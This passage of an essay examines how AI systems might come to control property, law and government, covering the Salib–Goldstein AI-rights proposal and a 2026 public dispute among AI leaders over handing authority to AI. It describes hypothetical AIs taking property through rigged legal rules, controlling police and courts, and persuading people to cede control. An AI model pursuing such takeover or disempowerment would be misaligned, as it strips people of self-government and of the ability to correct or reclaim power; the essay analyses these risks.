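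Assadi also points out that an ice cream seller on a beach is safe from Amazon, a far more sophisticated business. But Amazon is subject to a state that would punish it for stealing the cart, and that state still depends on people. If AIs ran the police and the courts too, the seller would have no protector independent of them. AIs could also take property without breaking any law. *Superintelligence and Law* describes AI agents using contracts and courts, and taking on law-making roles. Such agents could pass a rule that owners lose their shares unless they answer every legal notice within a minute, which no person could do without an AI's help.

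In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein describe a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AIs would both do better by keeping the peace, but each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does. To make peace more attractive, they propose giving AIs the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, so that both sides can profit from many small trades and have something to lose by fighting. Assadi notes that their proposal assumes AIs will want to buy human labour. People will have much less to trade once AIs no longer want it.

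Granting these rights would also weaken Davidson's case, because he expects people to stay rich by owning the capital, and Assadi wants AIs to own some of it. Davidson would want a person to be the ultimate owner of any AI-run company, unless there was strong evidence that its AIs were deeply aligned. A reader of Dwarkesh Patel's *Give AIs a stake in the future* also warned that AI-made culture might persuade people to give up control voluntarily. Property law can't prevent that, because owners are free to give away what they own.

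### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026, leaders of AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand control to AI. In *Handing over humanity*, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) had described someone at a big AI lab who saw no alternative to rule by a superintelligent AI and hoped it would be benevolent. The person would have preferred a different outcome, but rule by AI seemed much better than everyone dying.

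Two weeks later, Axios reported that a milder version of this view was common inside Anthropic. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, cited unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. They said some employees believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less if statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

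Mills also collected earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, who had said that people would want to turn "life-critical" decisions over to AI, and that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries used them first. In a 2024 essay, Amodei had described a possible economy in which AI systems distributed resources, perhaps according to values derived from people's own. But he had also said that people would often want to stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

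Rival executives were already criticizing the idea of a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*.

Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up legitimate government or self-determination. Axios stood by its story. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei opposes letting AI govern but often favours letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He would consider limits on AI that builds its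 own successors, and on uses that destroy jobs too quickly.

He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building the same kinds of products. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads AI at Microsoft, agreed about the slogans (Constantin, 2026, *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*). All of these people sell AI that replaces human decisions, and public hostility to AI could hurt their businesses, including Anthropic, whose shares had been trading for less than a week. Their statements are therefore weak evidence of what they will do.

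Amodei's distinction is clear for a cancer drug but much less clear inside a government. Choosing which tax returns to audit, who qualifies for a benefit and which suspect to watch are all tasks. A government that gave all of them to AI would have handed over much of its work without deciding to let AI govern. Such gradual change worries Kulveit. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, has a related fear that people will stop understanding the finance and politics that control their lives.

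Davidson thinks it could be a grave mistake not to give control to an aligned AI that would do better than people, who are often selfish and incompetent. Even if he is right about the results, someone who values self-government could reasonably refuse, just as a country might refuse a foreign ruler who would run it more efficiently. A handover would be easier to defend if people could take the power back. To do that, they would need to keep enough expertise to judge the AI's work, and be able to control weapons and computers even when they disagreed with the AI.

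Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks many people in the industry regard AI control of companies and governments as inevitable, whether or not they like it. He calls this view the silent consensus and rejects it in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), an essay adapted from a Harvard lecture. He writes for himself, not for OpenAI. His main evidence, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), is that someone who held this view five or ten years ago and heard what today's AI can do would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is.

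That is a fair criticism of forecasts about speed, but it has little bearing on where the process ends. Ball acknowledged that he could be wrong. He said that if autonomous AI companies begin to beat companies run by people, many of liberalism's basic principles may have to be abandoned. Investors would probably notice that change before voters did, because investors compare companies' results every quarter.
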